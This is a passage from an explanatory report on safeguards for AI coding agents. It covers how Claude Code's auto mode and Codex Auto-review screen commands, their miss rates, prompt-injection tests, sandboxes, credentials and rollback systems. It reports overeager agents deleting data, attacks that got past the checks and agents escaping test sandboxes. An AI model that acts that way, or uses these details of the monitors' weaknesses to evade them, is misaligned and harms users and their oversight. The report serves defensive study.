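Running the agent on the whole benchmark cost $672. Review would therefore cost more than 11 times as much as the code.

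Both assumptions are round numbers, and the total is proportional to each. The total would be $2,600 at ten minutes per solution and $31,200 at two hours. Half an hour may be too little time to find a flaw like the one in Home Assistant, which a reviewer could find only by studying other parts of the project. Ordinary code may need less scrutiny than the SusVibes tasks.

Haynes argues that better models make review more expensive because they produce more code to read, while the price of reading stays the same. The computing cost of each secure solution fell from about $19 with Claude Opus 5 to $10 with Fable 5.1, but there is no sign of a similar saving in human reading. The total cost will grow if cheaper code leads people to request more of it.

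The review cost per secure solution can still fall, because it depends on how many working solutions someone has to read to find a secure one. At $50 per review, it is $50 divided by the share of working solutions that are secure. That is about $168 for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a secure share of 29.7%, and about $120 for GPT-6 Astra, with 41.5%. If 90% of working solutions were secure, it would be about $56.

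These figures all assume that the reviewer recognises every flaw. If reviewers instead caught one flaw in seven, in line with the two developers out of 14, they would reject about 13 of Fable 5.1's 89 insecure solutions and accept the other 76 along with the 67 secure ones. The review would take 78 hours and cost $7,800, and about 53% of the accepted code would still be insecure, compared with 57% without review.

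Large companies still keep people involved. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, developers at Google review the code that AI generates. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* concluded that AI was automating some parts of AI research but that people remained involved.

Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that AI made 91.3% of code changes inside Google DeepMind in September, but only 11.9% of the requests to merge a change into the shared code were fully autonomous. For the other 88.1%, a person had to set the direction, correct the agent or rewrite parts of the code. A request could count as "fully autonomous" even with up to two rounds of human instructions.

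The 88.1% figure measures how often people take part, not how many mistakes they prevent. Some interventions may have stopped a serious error, while others may only have told the agent what to build next. DeepMind's engineers can also judge the code they are steering. A small shop owner usually can't, and would have to hire someone to read the deletion page or rely on reading the plan, the one kind of review that needs no programming knowledge.

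## Automatic checks, isolation and recovery

Someone who can't judge code, like the shop's owner, can still use automatic protections. Software can check each command before it runs, a sandbox or a password with limited access can restrict what the command reaches, and backups can restore what it damages. These measures mainly limit harm during the run, so they wouldn't add the missing login check to the shop's deletion page.

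### How auto mode judges a command

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second language model takes over answering permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced the mode for team subscribers on 24 March, and by July it was available to all users. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. Before a shell command runs, the second model checks whether the user authorised what the command would do.

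It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. According to Anthropic, "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question. More than 20 standard rules describe what to block, including mass deletion of stored data, switching off logs, searching for passwords and changing shared systems that the agent didn't create. Users can add their own rules and list the servers they trust.

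The second model receives only the user's messages and the actions the agent proposes. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but wrong justification can't influence the decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker may have planted instructions. When Anthropic included all this material, the check became worse at catching overeager actions. When the model received only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but also blocked some the user had plainly requested.

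Each decision has up to two stages. In the first, the model makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it flags a command, it reasons through the case before making a final decision.

When the check blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code prompts the user. In a fully unattended run, it stops instead, leaving the task unfinished.

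Auto mode also suspends the broad rules that many users had written to let the agent run any Python code. A separate program scans the text the agent reads and adds a warning if it looks like an attempt to redirect the agent.

### How often the check is wrong

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for two sets of real actions from its staff's sessions: 10,000 ordinary tool calls, and 52 overeager actions that an employee had refused or that Anthropic had identified afterwards.

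| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage checks only the commands that the first has flagged, so it can allow those commands but cannot block any others. It removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through.

The 17% miss rate represents nine misses in only 52 actions, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise switch off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully approve every action. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a miss rate of 81% on deliberately ambiguous requests. The paper says this result doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure because the workload was different.

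Anthropic has changed the check since then. Auto mode now never approves some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, so a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The check receives a project's current state before a command that could discard unsaved changes to it. It also looks up whether the destination of a code upload is public or private.

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, helped with some of these changes by inserting invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic reports that the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo withheld some attacks, so Anthropic couldn't tune the check to them. The new version caught about half of the withheld attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

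The 7% comes from Apollo's deliberately malicious attacks, so it does not replace the 17%, which comes from 52 actions by an agent that was trying to help. Auto mode's 11% miss rate in the comparison with human testers came from another set of commands, all clearly dangerous. Anthropic's August article gives no new figure for real overeager actions.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable mode in OpenAI's Codex, called Auto-review. Codex runs most commands in a sandbox without asking anyone. If the agent requests an action outside the sandbox, a second agent decides whether to allow it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. After four denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other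 three it stopped to ask the user.

Auto-review caught 90.3% of invented overeager actions. Auto mode caught 83% (a 17% miss rate), but Anthropic tested it on real actions, so the two results aren't comparable. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating the mode as a guarantee of security.

### A test with planted instructions

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to compare the two products' resistance to prompt injection in July 2026. The company wrote 72 scenarios in which the agent would come across an attacker's instructions during a task. A successful attack would have led to irreversible harm such as stolen data or financial fraud. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, making 720 attempts per model and mode. These are the results that Anthropic published:

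| Model and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| Claude models with permission checks off (average) | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack even without auto mode, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Auto-review and its accompanying sandbox cut the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol by more than two thirds. Because the models themselves differed so much in their resistance to attacks, the results can't establish which company has the better check.

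Anthropic paid for the test but did not see the scenarios beforehand. Trajectory Labs supplied the same browser connection for both products, so the test excluded the protections in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83% may no longer apply.

None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but they were ten tries at each of 72 scenarios, and repeated tries at the same scenario are not independent tests. If only the scenarios count as independent, the success rate on similar attacks could still be as high as about 4%. Within weeks of publication, an outside researcher reported an attack that got past auto mode (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*).

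Willison had accepted in early August that auto mode was better than constant prompts, but he wanted more independent confirmation. He preferred to run agents where they can't reach any data or tools that could cause harm. When Anthropic launched auto mode, it also recommended isolated environments, even with the check switched on.

### Sandboxes and network limits

In a sandbox, the operating system blocks access to anything outside the permitted area, so the sandbox doesn't have to recognise dangerous commands. The same limits apply to every program a command starts. A sandbox that limited agents to the project folder would have protected the home folders they deleted in earlier incidents.

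Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. Without network restrictions, an agent that follows an attacker's instructions can send out anything it can read, and without file restrictions, it can change files elsewhere on the computer to get around the network restriction. In Claude Code's sandbox, commands can write only to the working folder, and all internet traffic passes through a separate program that allows connections to approved addresses. Codex's default sandbox has no network access.

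Anthropic's staff saw 84% fewer permission prompts because commands inside the sandbox no longer need approval. With fewer interruptions, users should also be able to give the remaining prompts more attention, though Anthropic did not measure this.

A sandbox does not protect what is inside it or what the agent can reach from it. An agent allowed to edit the shop's project can delete the whole project, and an agent with an open connection to the live database can delete orders. Sandboxes can also fail, and in 2026 some agents escaped the test environments meant to contain them.

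Sandboxes also interfere with legitimate work. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found that an ill-suited sandbox contributed to 41. Some sandboxes blocked tests, builds or access to the graphics processor. The harness then offered to rerun the command without the sandbox, and repeated offers pushed users to switch it off altogether.

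### What restrictions cost in completed tasks

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much restrictions hindered 12 agents on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench. Each agent worked first without restrictions, then as an ordinary user without administrator rights. In the strictest setting, it could also reach only a fixed list of internet addresses and write only to a small part of the disk. The agents were not told about the limits and discovered them through error messages.

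Under the strictest setting, the success rate fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and the computing cost rose by between 16% and 167%. Two agents show how differently the same limits can work out:

| Setting | GPT-5.6 Luna: tasks solved | Cost of 89 tasks | Grok 4.5: tasks solved | Cost of 89 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 71.9% | $13.28 | 82.0% | $46.20 |
| No administrator rights | 56.6% | $14.25 | 73.0% | $81.59 |
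| All restrictions | 53.9% | $15.41 | 74.9% | $123.49 |

GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell much more, while Grok 4.5 kept most of its success rate but cost well over twice as much to run. For both models, removing administrator rights caused nearly all of the drop. Further limits on files and the network barely changed the number of tasks solved, though they raised Grok 4.5's costs again.

Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible under the strictest setting because they required something it forbids, which can explain a loss of at most 7.9 points. The rest of the loss came from tasks that still had a permitted solution, but where agents ran out of time or submitted something wrong. Agents might have avoided some of that loss if they had known the limits from the start, but the experiment didn't test this.

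The losses may also be slightly exaggerated, because some of the benchmark's tests rejected valid solutions that used a different method because of the restrictions. Many Terminal-Bench tasks also involve installing or configuring system software, which requires administrator rights more often than adding a page to a web shop does.

### Limited credentials and separate systems

A password or access token can carry its own limits. A *read-only* credential would let the shop's agent find the 312 test customers but not delete them. An *expiring* credential stops working after a set time, so an old token in a forgotten file is useless to an agent that finds it. A *scoped* credential works only for certain operations or parts of a system. In the PocketOS incident, the company had created the token to manage web addresses, but it could also delete a production database.

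An agent can upload code without holding the real credential. In the web version of Claude Code, Anthropic keeps the user's GitHub credentials outside the sandbox, so code running inside it can't steal them. The agent has a substitute credential that works only with an intermediate program. When the agent uploads code, this program checks that the code is going to the agreed branch, then adds the real credential and forwards the upload.

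These limits take time to set up, because somebody has to work out what each task needs. If the credential is too narrow, the agent stops or looks for another way. A long run may fail halfway if the credential expires. If the agent has read-only access, a person or another program still has to carry out the deletion. Read-only access also doesn't prevent leaks, because an agent that can read the customer list can pass it on unless the network is restricted.

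Keeping test and production systems separate protects against commands run on the wrong system, as long as the agent has no credentials for production. Replit introduced this separation after its agent erased Lemkin's data. The shop's agent could develop its clean-up code on a copy of the database, where deleting a real customer's orders would do no harm.

The copy has to resemble the live system closely enough to reveal mistakes. If it lacks the customer from Contest Prints, the faulty search for "test" will appear to work. A full copy of the customer data would include that customer, but the data could then leak from the copy as well. Someone must eventually apply the change to production, and that step needs its own check or backup.

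### Running only a safe part of the language

Another approach is to restrict the code itself. STELP, a system that Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *STELP*, built at the bank Capital One, never runs a model's Python program directly. It works in three steps:

1. It breaks the program down into its grammatical parts, such as assignments, loops and function calls.
2. It compares each part with a list of what the operator allows. The list might permit arithmetic and two approved tools, and forbid opening files or network connections.
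3. If the program passes, STELP executes a guarded translation of it statement by statement, with time limits and a separate program that handles calls to outside tools.

If STELP rejects a program, it returns the reason so the model can write a permitted version. Shinde and colleagues tested STELP on 164 harmless programs and 470 to which they had added something unsafe, such as an endless loop. It blocked all 470 unsafe programs and allowed 98.1% of the harmless ones. CodeShield, a scanner from Meta, blocked 68% of the unsafe programs and allowed 93% of the harmless ones.

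The researchers had written the permission list so that these same harmless programs would run. A list written before anyone had seen the programs would probably have blocked more of them. The samples were also short functions based on HumanEval, far simpler than what an agent writes for a whole project.

STELP's delay is a minor issue, averaging about five milliseconds and reaching a maximum of about half a second. Its restrictions are a bigger problem. It handles only Python, while an agent that builds software constantly needs shell commands, outside packages and access to files. STELP is better suited to a narrow service in which a model writes short scripts that call a few approved tools. The shop could use it for a nightly sales report, but could hardly use it to have an agent rebuild the website.

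### Version history, backups and delayed deletion

If a harmful command gets through, someone may still be able to restore what it changed. Programmers normally rely on *version history*, usually kept with the program Git, which stores earlier states of a project's files. This makes many mistakes easy to reverse, but Zhong and colleagues point out two gaps. Git covers only the files that developers have told it to track, and they often exclude large files and those containing passwords. It also keeps the history in an ordinary folder inside the project, where an agent can delete it along with everything else. Git doesn't cover the contents of a live database either.

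A backup covers what version history leaves out, provided the agent's credentials can't change or delete the backup. This requires a separate account, ideally with another company or on another machine. A backup restores data only as it was when the backup was made. If the shop backs up every night, a deletion at a random moment loses an average of 12 hours of new orders. Hourly backups reduce this to half an hour but need more storage.

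With *delayed deletion*, a service marks data as deleted but keeps it for a while, such as the 48 hours that Railway now allows. The owner pays for the storage in the meantime, and data that should disappear, such as a customer's details after an erasure request, stays longer.

The delay helps only if someone notices the harm in time. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell when users noticed, 83% noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. Most of the cases that users never noticed were demonstrations in which security researchers made an agent leak passwords. A single real customer's record missing from the shop's database could also easily go unnoticed for more than two days.

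How much people recover in practice is uncertain. In the reports that gave the outcome, 31% of the harm was easy to undo, 29% took substantial effort to undo and 40% was permanent. The reports run from February 2024 to March 2026 and, like other public accounts of accidents, probably overrepresent serious losses.

### Running commands as a transaction

Databases have long used *transactions*, groups of changes that either all take effect or none do. Several research systems apply the idea to agents. The agent works on what looks like the real system, but its changes go to a temporary layer. If the result is acceptable, the research system *commits* the changes, making them permanent. Otherwise it *rolls back* to the earlier state.

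Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, which takes a snapshot of the files after every command and shows the agent which ones changed. In 11 tasks, a routine command had a destructive side effect, such as a code-checking tool that deleted source files. Claude Code reversed the damage on its own in eight of them. In the other three, it treated the changes as normal, but YoloFS still held them back so the user could reject them.

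Nobody reviews the held changes in a one-shot run, so the outcome depends on whether the agent notices its own mistake. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested YoloFS on 102 similar tasks without a final human review. Harm remained in 35.3% of the tasks with YoloFS and in 7.8% with their own system, CAPER.

CAPER uses a separate model to decide whether to keep a command's changes. CAPER takes a snapshot, runs the command in an isolated container without a network connection, and lists what changed. The separate model then compares this list with the user's request. If it approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, CAPER restores the snapshot and tells the agent why the changes were rejected. The separate model doesn't have to predict what a script will do, which was difficult in the case of the 48,218 deleted files.

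Giving the separate model a list of the command's effects mostly reduces false alarms. Wu and colleagues paired each dangerous task with a harmless one that had the same request and command. The model blocked the command in 61.8% of the harmless tasks without the list, but in only 1.0% with it.

With no check, agents caused harm in 19.7% of tasks on SABER, a benchmark of 682 development tasks with a risk of harm. The rate was 14.8% in Claude Code's auto mode and 6.7% with CAPER, but those two figures come from different harnesses. When Wu and colleagues ran CAPER inside Claude Code, the rate was 10.0%, which is the fairest figure to compare with auto mode's 14.8%. They also used an OpenAI model to make auto mode's decisions, so the 14.8% doesn't measure the product as Anthropic ships it.

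With CAPER, agents completed 48.6% of the SABER tasks without harm, compared with 57.4% when nothing checked them. A typical decision takes 3.2 seconds and the container adds about half a second, which adds up to roughly an hour over 1,000 commands. The same model took just as long to decide without seeing the commands' effects.

### Effects that cannot be undone

A rollback can only undo changes to things the system controls. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* notes that restoring a snapshot of files can't "un-send" a web request. If the shop's agent emails 312 people to tell them their accounts are closed, restoring the database won't remove the message from their inboxes.

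Leaked data is the clearest case of damage that can't be fully undone. The owner can replace a leaked password, which makes the old one useless, but can't replace customers' names and addresses, and no one can confirm that every copy has been deleted. Payments and orders to suppliers are easier to remedy, because a refund or cancellation can offset them. Database engineers call this *compensation*. It may cost money, and it depends on the other party's cooperation.

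Software for rollback is still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 research works on agents that keep information over long periods, found that only 27 offered any form of it.

Compensation cannot unsend a message, so some systems delay sending it. *Atomix* (2026) holds back irreversible effects until the transaction commits. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole task as one transaction. It writes file changes to a shadow copy and holds outgoing messages and requests in an outbox. It checks how the steps fit together before releasing anything.

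Cordon's main example is an agent that investigates a system failure. The agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message to the team. Each step is reasonable on its own, but the message may reveal the key to people who shouldn't have it. Cordon records that the message derives from the log and can block the message. In 45 such workflows, Cordon stopped all the violations before they took effect, while imitations of existing defences stopped 14. The researchers designed both the workflows and the imitations, so the gap could be smaller elsewhere.

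An outbox is awkward when the agent needs an answer to continue. For example, an agent that has to place an order with a supplier and then enter the confirmation number can't enter it until the order has actually been placed. Either the order is released early, based on less information, or the task has to wait.

### How many losses remain in a year

An invented example shows how the protections combine. Suppose a company's agents run N = 1,000 commands a day, and a share d = 1 in 10,000 would destroy something valuable. The check misses a share m = 17% of these, and a share u = 5% of the resulting damage is beyond recovery. If a miss and an unrecoverable loss are independent of each other, the expected number of lasting losses per year is

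365 × N × d × m × u.

The agents attempt 365,000 commands a year, about 36 of them destructive. The check misses about six of those. With 95% of the damage recoverable, that leaves about 0.31 lasting losses a year, or roughly one every three years.

This is an average, so the first loss could come next week. If losses occur at random, the company has a 27% chance of at least one in the first year and a 61% chance within three years. The uncertainty in the 17% alone means the average interval could be anywhere from about two to six years.

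The check also blocks 0.4% of harmless commands. That is about four a day, or 1,460 a year, compared with about 30 destructive ones, so about 98% of its blocks would be false alarms. This is tolerable if the agent finds another way to do the task, but a person who had to review every block would soon expect all of them to be mistaken.

Isolation changes the estimate most directly. If the company moved 90% of the work to disposable copies, and destructive commands were spread evenly across the work, only about four a year would reach anything valuable. Lasting losses would fall to about one every 32 years.

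### When the protections fail together

The multiplication is valid only if damage from the commands the checks miss is as recoverable as damage from other commands. One cause can defeat several protections at once. In the PocketOS incident, the deletion also made the backups unavailable because they were on the same volume. A misleading name in a settings file can lead an agent to treat a live database as a test copy, and the same name may have led whoever set up the backups to leave that database out.

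The following table keeps the 36 destructive commands and the 17% miss rate but changes the assumptions about recovery.

| Assumption | Lasting losses per year | One loss about every |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures, 5% unrecoverable | 0.31 | 3 years |
| One missed command in ten also destroys the backups | 0.90 | 13 months |
| The check misses every unrecoverable command | 1.8 | 7 months |
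| 40% unrecoverable, as in the public reports | 2.5 | 5 months |

In the second row, a tenth of the missed commands cause a lasting loss because they also destroy the backups, and 5% of the remaining damage is unrecoverable, as before. The third row is the worst case that still fits the original figures. Of the 36 destructive commands, 5% (1.8) are unrecoverable, and the check misses all of them. It still stops 83% of all destructive commands, but the company suffers as many lasting losses as it would with no check.

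In the first and third rows, the check misses the same share of commands and the same share of damage is unrecoverable. Only the overlap between missed commands and unrecoverable damage differs, and that difference makes lasting losses about six times as frequent. Published miss rates don't measure this overlap, because a missed deletion counts the same whether or not a backup exists.

A company can reduce the overlap by making sure that no single credential or mistake can affect both the data and its backup. It can test part of this on a practice copy of its systems by using the agent's credentials to try to delete a database and its backups, then trying to restore the database.
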